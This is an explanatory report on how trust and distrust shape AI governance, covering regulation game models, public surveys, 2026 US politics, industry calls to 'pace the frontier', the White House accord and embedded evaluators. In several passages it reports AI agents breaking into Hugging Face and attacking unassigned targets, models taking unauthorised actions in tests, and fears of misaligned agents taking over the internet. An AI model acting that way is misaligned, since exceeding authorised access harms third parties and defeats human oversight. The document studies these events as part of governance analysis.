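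To explain the pattern, Aghion and colleagues built a model in which families raise their children to be either honest or dishonest, and the children can start businesses when they grow up. A dishonest owner's business does more harm to everyone else, for example through pollution, than it earns. People vote on whether officials should control who may open a business, but the officials come from the same population and can't tell honest owners from dishonest ones. Honest officials refuse everybody, while dishonest officials ask for a bribe, which only dishonest owners will pay, and only if their business earns enough to cover it.

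Suppose each business is equally likely to earn any amount from 0 to 1, and each dishonest one does 2 units of harm. If everyone is dishonest and there is no regulation, every business opens. The average business earns 0.5 and does 2 units of harm, a net loss of 1.5 per person. Under regulation, officials make the most by demanding a bribe of 0.5, so only the better-earning half of the businesses open. These earn 0.75 on average, for a net loss of 1.25 each, or about 0.63 per person. Corrupt regulation still leaves a loss, but a smaller one, because it keeps out half of the harmful businesses. Aghion and colleagues summarise the view of people in such a society as "Government is bad, but business is worse." With these numbers, regulation is better when more than about 27 percent of people are dishonest.

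The model has two stable outcomes. Where people expect honesty, they vote against regulation, and honesty pays slightly better than dishonesty. Where they expect dishonesty, they vote for regulation. Regulation makes bribery a source of income and shuts honest people out of business, so families raise dishonest children and distrust persists.

Survey data support the prediction that people may want more control even from a government they distrust. In a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted their government were about 3 percentage points more likely than others to say that a planned economy could be preferable to a market one, and those who distrusted foreign companies were 8 points more likely. The model also predicts that removing controls in a distrustful society will increase the demand for them. If this applies to AI, governments that deregulate it while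 voters distrust the companies that build it could increase demand for regulation.

These effects are small, and the data can't prove what caused them. The number of steps needed to open a shop also doesn't show whether the rules prevent harm.

### What surveys about AI show

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. The other two differences mattered about a quarter as much. Americans preferred government authority to company authority,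 although most of them have little confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, which suggests that they trust companies even less.

But neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government predicted whether a person thought AI needed regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk, or knew more about it, were more likely to think it did. By contrast, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans surveyed in 2023 were more likely to favour slowing or banning advanced AI if they trusted the government more, and less likely to if they trusted AI companies more.

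The difference may come from the questions. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", which someone can accept while distrusting the politicians who would write it, whereas supporting a ban means giving those politicians a lot of power. Lundgren and Tallberg also controlled for perceived risk, so if distrust of companies makes people see AI as more dangerous, their analysis would miss part of the effect of that distrust. The two surveys give little reason to think that distrust of government stops people from wanting AI rules in general, but it may weaken support for the strictest ones.

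### A game between users, developers and regulators

A public that wants rules still needs a regulator to enforce them. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled this in *Trust AI Regulation?*, where users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to make it safe, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best move.

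In one of their simulations, a safe system is worth 4 to its user. A developer earns 4 if people use its system, and safety costs it 0.5. An enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding if people use AI. Enforcement costs it 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it punishes an unsafe developer. Suppose also that an unsafe system leaves its user worse off by 2. Each cell in this table gives the payoffs to the user, developer and regulator, in that order.

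| Developer and regulator | Users who adopt regardless | Users who adopt only if the regulator enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, enforcing | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Safe, not enforcing | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Unsafe, enforcing | −2, 2.5, 3 | −2, 2.5, 3 |
| Unsafe, not enforcing | −2, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

If users adopt regardless, the regulator always does better by not enforcing. Without fines, the developer earns 4 from an unsafe system and 3.5 from a safe one, so it builds the unsafe one. Users lose 2 each and eventually give up on AI, which leaves all three groups with nothing. If an unsafe system were still slightly useful, people would keep using it and nobody would make it safer.

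When users are discerning, a regulator that stops enforcing gets 0 instead of 3.5, so it enforces. The developer then earns 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe, so it chooses safety. Users get 4, which is more than blind trusters get, because the regulator loses its funding if it neglects its work.

People who refuse AI whatever the regulator does give the regulator no reason to improve, and neither do people who use AI regardless. With these numbers, a developer gains from safety only if more than a third of people are willing to use AI under an effective regulator, because the model's fines apply only to systems that people use.

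Alalawi and colleagues also simulated paying regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers. In some cases this produced a cycle. Regulators enforced the rules, and developers switched to safe development. With nobody left to catch, regulators stopped enforcing, and unsafe development returned.

Conditional trust also fails if enforcement is too expensive. When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement in their model from 0.5 to 5, which exceeded the regulator's funding, discerning users could not keep AI safe. This is a realistic worry because testing the most advanced AI models takes costly computing power and scarce experts. The paper suggests that governments pay to build up this capacity.

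Some of the model's assumptions are questionable. Most public regulators get their budgets from legislatures, whether or not people use the product, so the funding rule fits private auditors better. The model also depends on users knowing which regulators are effective. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators because the earlier version didn't explain how users would find out. In the model, unsafe systems harm only the people who use them. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot isn't protected if a stranger uses it to design a weapon, so discerning users can't replace regulation of catastrophic risks.

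### Restriction without better governance

Distrust can also lead to rules that restrict a technology without addressing what people fear about it. An opinion article in IPS Journal compares AI with genetically modified food, vaccines and nuclear power.

The public had high confidence in biotechnology in the early 1990s, but by the end of the decade European countries were considering bans on genetically modified organisms. By 2020, only 27 percent of people in the United States thought modified food was safe, compared with about 88 percent of scientists in a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The EU allows farmers to grow almost no modified crops, but it imports millions of tonnes of modified soy for animal feed, and shops don't have to label meat from animals raised on it. European shoppers who distrust the technology are therefore probably eating that meat.

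In Germany, public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster led the government to close all of the country's nuclear plants, the last of them in 2023. Coal-fired power stations replaced much of the lost electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out cost Germany billions of euros a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. Distrust of nuclear power produced the policy its opponents wanted, but it also increased the harm from coal.

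The share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 40 percent in 2024. IPS Journal attributes this less to new evidence than to suspicions, which many people also have about AI, that companies put profit first and that industry controls the regulators. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines, saying this would restore public trust, though the dismissals did not make any vaccine safer.

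In these three cases, many experts thought the public was exaggerating the danger. Many AI experts share the public's worries, so distrust of AI companies may be more justified. It can still lead to poorly aimed rules. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, and some would have halted data centre construction. A halt may spare a town noise and higher electricity bills, but the developer can train the same model somewhere else.

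### American politics in 2026

The United States is a good place to test both arguments because its citizens distrust AI companies and the government. New York and Illinois completed their laws on frontier models in 2026 despite President Trump's executive order against state regulation. Governors of both parties objected to the order. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted his state would continue to regulate AI.

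Congress, however, had passed no equivalent law by early December 2026. Its most detailed proposal was a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to get an independent audit every six months and would have imposed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Those terms are stricter than any of the state laws. In exchange, states would have been barred for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems.

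Low trust makes this trade hard to accept, because states would give up laws they control for protection that depends on a federal agency, under an administration that has opposed most AI regulation. The Senate had earlier rejected a broad ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Transformer's *A deal not worth making* says Democrats want more exceptions to such a ban, and each one is likely to lose Republican votes. It also warns that critics would see safety advocates' support for a deal as proof that the advocates were "in bed with industry".

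The November midterm elections showed how voters felt about AI, but their effect on policy is harder to judge. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several had campaigned against data centres or the AI industry.

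Two campaign networks with money from the AI industry backed candidates in the midterms. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The win rates aren't comparable, because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado.

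Alex Bores's campaign for Congress in Manhattan was the clearest test of whether distrust of the AI industry could win an election. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first target in 2025. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack helped his campaign. But Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, after Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him and Public First had spent $15 million for him.

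It is also unclear how many of the November results had to do with AI. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and both networks largely stayed out of most general election races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Voters who distrusted AI companies also had no campaign network free of those companies' money. Half of the $80 million that Public First's main group had raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A legislator could easily discount that group's warnings for the reason given earlier.

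The new majorities take over in January 2027, but they fall well short of the two thirds of each house needed to override a presidential veto. Their leaders haven't agreed on how to handle AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' authority. These legislators each want to handle AI themselves, which is the opposite of diffusion of responsibility, though the delay may look the same to the public.

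The American record supports both arguments. Distrust accompanied action where a person or institution could act alone, as when a voter chose a candidate or a state passed a law. It was more of an obstacle where groups that distrusted each other had to agree, as in Congress or among rival developers. But the record can't show that distrust caused either result, since Congress also moves slowly on matters unrelated to AI.

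### Well-placed trust

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and later talks, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't, rather than to trust more. This requires evidence that a particular party is competent, honest and reliable in a particular task. A campaign to make the public feel better about AI would fail by this standard if it raised trust in careful and careless companies equally.

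High trust can also cause deferral. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, and models users who deal with a developer ten times. In its main example, a developer earns 4 each time someone uses its system, safety costs 0.5, and the fine for an unsafe system is only 0.1. If a user never checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one earns 3.5, so blind trust makes carelessness more profitable. A user who checks every time leaves after the first bad experience, so the unsafe developer earns 3.9 only once in ten rounds, an average of 0.39 a round.

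In the simulations, developers became safe when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles as users checked less and developers took advantage. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned the product. A fine above 0.5, the cost of being safe, can keep developers safe even if users never check, but the model leaves out the work of discovering faults, which someone else would have to do if users didn't.

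Evidence of the same effect outside models is limited. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, as one would expect if they were leaving the problem to the companies. The bystanders who became less willing to use a defibrillator when they recognised someone competent nearby may have deferred for a similar reason. Neither study shows that an organisation would do the same.

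O'Neill suggests that those who want to be trusted should make themselves vulnerable to the people whose trust they want, as a shop does when it lets customers return anything they don't like. An AI developer could do this by agreeing to compensate victims without making them prove it was careless. The promise would be expensive for a developer whose systems often hurt people, so it would give the public a better reason to trust the company than an advertisement.

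## What happened when AI leaders called for a slowdown in 2026?

Between June and November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies warned that AI was improving faster than they could make it safe, and asked governments and rivals to help them slow down. They called this pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. They asked for help even though each of them could have slowed their own company without it.

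### Two answers in June

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how much the company already relied on Claude to develop its next model. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. They wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way everyone could verify.

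Favaro and Clark argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause because it would only change which company was in front. For a useful pause, several rich companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, after agreeing on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Each would also need proof that the others had stopped, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. They noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had managed to verify a treaty on nuclear missiles, but that such arrangements took decades to build.

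This is the position of a player in an assurance game that isn't yet confident the others will cooperate. Anthropic also risked little by taking it. Nobody could verify a pause in June 2026, so the company was unlikely to have to carry one out soon. It did promise to help build the means of verification, and whether it keeps that promise is easier to judge.

OpenAI gave a different answer that week, saying that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its blueprint for a federal framework would have written recent and pending state laws into federal law, as Khan explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In another June document, OpenAI said it wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.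 The same document listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, and OpenAI thought AI systems might be doing a significant share of its research by March 2028.

OpenAI had a point, since nobody elected a company to decide how fast society should change. But it left the decision to governments that had no plan to make it, and kept developing AI in the meantime.

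### The July statement

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 and quoted the central request, that the US government work with other countries to help build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier".

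The signatories wanted a way to slow AI development but had not agreed on when to use it. Their main argument, The Decoder reported, was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but the personal comments some of them added showed that they disagreed about much else. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

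Most employees did not sign the open letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count that put the signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff, with headcounts estimated from LinkedIn. He noticed that xAI was missing. The low percentages are weak evidence of what the other employees thought, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

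### Amodei's plan

Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted some of their training before any government responded. Anthropic paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions in tests. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet security targets before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies, both preparing to go public, seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

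By 2026, the warnings were coming from leaders of the AI companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes.

On September 12, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. In the Hugging Face break-in, a group of agents had also attacked targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

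He asked every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, who would check whether the company kept its safety promises and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He wanted democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, especially China's, to the extent that they could verify it.

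Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, but made no such promise about speed. This difference fits the games, because an evaluator inside one company is useful even if no other company has one, while a speed limit that binds only one company mostly benefits its competitors.

The speed limits also raised an antitrust problem. The law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to train fewer or weaker models could look like a violation. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

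Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. The blogger Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal, and that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

### The replies

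President Trump rejected a slowdown because of the rivalry with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that expects the winner to take everything has good reason to race, unless it thinks losing control of the technology would do much more harm than winning would do good. Trump's answer therefore partly reflected a disagreement about the danger, and more trust in China would not have been enough to change it.

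Alberto reports that China said the plan came from a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The criticism had some merit, because Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept restricting its access to advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why the country that is behind should help preserve its rival's lead.

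David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, pointed out that companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down. He was right, because nothing obliges a company to start its next training run on a given date. But his objection is much weaker against a company that wants its rivals bound as well than against one that wants to be made to act. It also doesn't cover an agreement between competitors, which may well need the government's permission.

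Vice President JD Vance suspected a "Trojan horse", a safety proposal that concealed another purpose. Some critics suggested that the purpose might be regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Others suggested a cartel, in which companies that ought to compete agree to hold back together.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, repeated the first charge in November. He argued that only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules, so the incumbents would write them and then shut out competitors. He added that Amodei worried a great deal about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who would have the power to switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

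Parts of Amodei's later proposals are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. He would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, let states pass stricter ones, and keep companies liable for carelessness even if they complied with every regulation. But a start-up that caught up with the leaders would then face costs that the leaders could already afford. Le Pogam's worry about officials is also fair. Two months before Amodei wrote, the Commerce Department had allowed two of Anthropic's models back on the market without publishing a rule on when it might remove them again.

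A company can partly overcome such suspicions by doing something that costs it money.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

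The document fits on one page. Each company undertakes to

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they might help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or break into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the reports.

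The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it.

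The accord creates very little accountability by Bovens's definition. Each company answers to a committee of its own board, which has no duty to tell the public anything. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its directors can hardly overrule him. The promises may have some indirect force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about what they do. The accord does at least list tasks for each company, which some of the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House did not.

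None of the four undertakings limits how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories, including the government and OpenAI, also declared in September that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In June, OpenAI had said that governments must set the rules. Neither the government nor OpenAI had refused responsibility, but it was still nobody's job to decide how fast development should go.

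During Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the White House did move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauded this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it might keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, a benefit both governments can see even though they distrust each other.

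### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluation began within about a month of Amodei's essay. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the research organisation that had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

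These terms are better than the ones METR had for its investigation at OpenAI, where the company could remove almost any non-public information. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

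Security professionals disagreed about how valuable this was. John Strand, who owns a security firm, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that the comparison with banking works against Anthropic because large banks get teams of resident examiners. Both comments appear in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had about 5,570 staff on LinkedIn in July, or more than 900 for each of the six METR employees.

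Anthropic also chooses the evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement. The evaluators can't stop a training run or a release, so their influence depends on what they publish and who acts on it.

### Anthropic's delay and five principles

The companies kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of that month. These releases were consistent with Amodei's request, since he had said that pacing would not halt training or technical progress, but they meant that customers saw no sign of a slowdown.

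On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November to January. He wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no security incident had prompted it, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to this kind of work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also held back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

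Amodei set out five principles for a federal law and presented Anthropic's steps as a start on them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that these steps were experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic was doing by November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training, internal use and release, and public reports of serious incidents | Publishing risk reports |
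| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release | Working with outside evaluators that it chose itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Hosting six METR staff |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors | Trying a 14-day wait |
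| Pacing the frontier | Power to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety | Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks |

The law would make independent testing compulsory and give an agency a say in the pace of AI development, which would fill two of the "Nobody" entries in the table of legal duties. Amodei did not propose values for the thresholds. He argued that self-regulation wasn't enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

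How much a waiting period would slow AI development depends on its length. If a company takes 120 days to develop each generation of models, and can't start until the previous generation is available to help, it produces about three generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce this to 2.7, and a 90-day wait to 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models and safety research is exempt. The wait would still give people some time to study a new model before it helped to design the next.

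The effect of the six-week delay on Anthropic is also uncertain. Amodei called it "very substantial", since the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is half of it. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, so it may train the next model faster once it begins and release it less than six weeks late.

Nobody outside Anthropic knew that it had planned to start in November, so outsiders can't tell a six-week delay from an ordinary schedule change. METR's staff may be able to, since they work inside the company. Until they or someone else confirms the delay, the public has only Anthropic's word. The company had sold shares for the first time eleven days earlier and had reason to look both careful and fast.

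Others thought the steps were far too small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that federal law should not displace stricter state laws or weaken liability. But he called even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate", and objected that the company is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race too.

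### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were too far beyond human understanding, so they proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

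To measure capability, OpenAI suggested perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

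The perplexity figure depends on which text a company uses and how it divides the text into pieces, so two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Pachocki has conceded this, and that perplexity misses what models gain from reasoning step by step, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures, but it calculates them with internal code that outsiders can't check.

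Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for the first limit or say who would verify compliance or punish companies that broke it. They gave governments no specific role, although they wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. This was far from OpenAI's position in June. Amodei wanted the law to decide, while OpenAI now relied on standards shared by the companies.

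They wrote that they wanted such standards because OpenAI had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other companies were working to comparable standards.

### Deferral, fear or disagreement

The signs for telling these motives apart give a fairly clear answer for some parties and none for others.

| Party | What it did | Most likely reason for not slowing down further |
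|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Said it would expect to pause if others verifiably did, then delayed one model alone | Fear of acting alone, and disagreement with stopping altogether |
| OpenAI | Said governments must set the rules, paused some training, then asked for common standards | Deferral in June, fear of acting alone by November |
| Google | Signed the accord and kept releasing models after Hassabis had backed pacing | Unclear |
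| Trump administration | Rejected a slowdown and left safety to each company | Disagreement, rivalry with China, and deferral to companies on safety |
| China's government | Dismissed the plan as a way to hold China back | Distrust of the proposer |

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for rules that would bind everyone, as a company afraid of acting alone would do if it learned that the danger was greater. Anthropic also accepted evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do so, which put it at little competitive disadvantage.

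Fear doesn't explain all of Anthropic's conduct. In June the company wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Two of those reasons would remain if every company in the democracies agreed to stop. A verified agreement would therefore probably slow Anthropic down, but it might not get the company to halt for long.

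In June, OpenAI said another party was in charge, which is a sign of deferral. By November, it was instead complaining that it couldn't see what its rivals were doing. California's lawsuit may reveal internal documents showing which of these concerns mattered more when the company set its schedules.

The Trump administration is harder to classify, because it disagreed with the call to slow down but accepted that AI needs some safeguards. It had companies promise to regulate themselves, although it had the power to do more, as it had shown in June by taking two models off the market.

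Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", and Google then released models rapidly. Its behaviour is consistent with several explanations. Google may think its safeguards are good enough. It may also be unwilling to stop while its competitors continue, or content to let them take the lead on safety.

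### What acting first achieved

Anthropic's conduct in the autumn weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. In February it had dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind, but in November it delayed training unilaterally. Sacks was right that a company could do this. But Anthropic chose a delay short enough to leave it in the race, and no rule would have punished it for starting on time, so the episode doesn't show that a company could stop for a year and stay in the race.

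Amodei thinks a company can get others to adopt safety practices by adopting them first, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He relies mainly on recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

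Embedded evaluators are the best evidence for Amodei's view. Anthropic committed to them on September 12, Altman followed within days, and by the end of the month six companies had promised in the accord to bring in an external auditor or evaluator. That promise is weaker than Anthropic's, since an auditor need not have anything like an employee's access, and the Hugging Face break-in would have increased the pressure for outside checks anyway. Still, others moved in the same direction after one company took a visible and fairly easy first step.

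The training delay has neither advantage, because it is expensive if real and rivals can't see it. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI described its own pause in September but announced no new one to match Anthropic's. In the assurance game, a hidden delay of uncertain length would do little to make a rival more confident that both sides will hold back. Anthropic could make the delay more convincing by letting METR publish the date pretraining begins and the safety targets the company had to meet first.

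## How have other fields made someone answerable?

By the end of 2026 nobody was responsible for deciding how fast AI should develop, and the companies, the White House and foreign governments disagreed about who should be. The people who build tower blocks and run airlines, banks and reactors have had similar disputes. The law now names somebody who must answer for a failure in each of those fields, but there is still no such arrangement for climate change.

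### Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, got into the outside wall and climbed to the roof within half an hour. Seventy-two people died. Builders had finished refurbishing the tower a year earlier, covering it in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

The organisation that managed the block for the local council had hired an architect, a main contractor and a fire consultancy, Exova. The contractor had brought in a cladding specialist, and the council's building control officers had to approve the work. Any of them could have found out that the panels were dangerous. Exova wrote that the project would not make fire more likely to spread across the outside walls, but promised to confirm this in a later version of its report. It never wrote that version, and nobody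 insisted on seeing it. The cladding specialist paid little attention to fire because it expected the others, and ultimately building control, to make sure the design was safe.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, found that the people who chose the materials had each thought someone else was responsible for checking them. Building control approval should have exposed the mistakes before the work started, but it didn't. Like Thompson, the inquiry declined to blame everyone together, and so many parties had made errors that it criticised each of the main organisations in a separate chapter.

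The inquiry also found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation, so builders who trusted their test results were relying on misleading evidence. Property developers could hire a private inspector instead of using the council's, and the inquiry thought these inspectors had a conflict of interest because they needed builders' business. An AI company that picks its own evaluators creates a similar but milder conflict.

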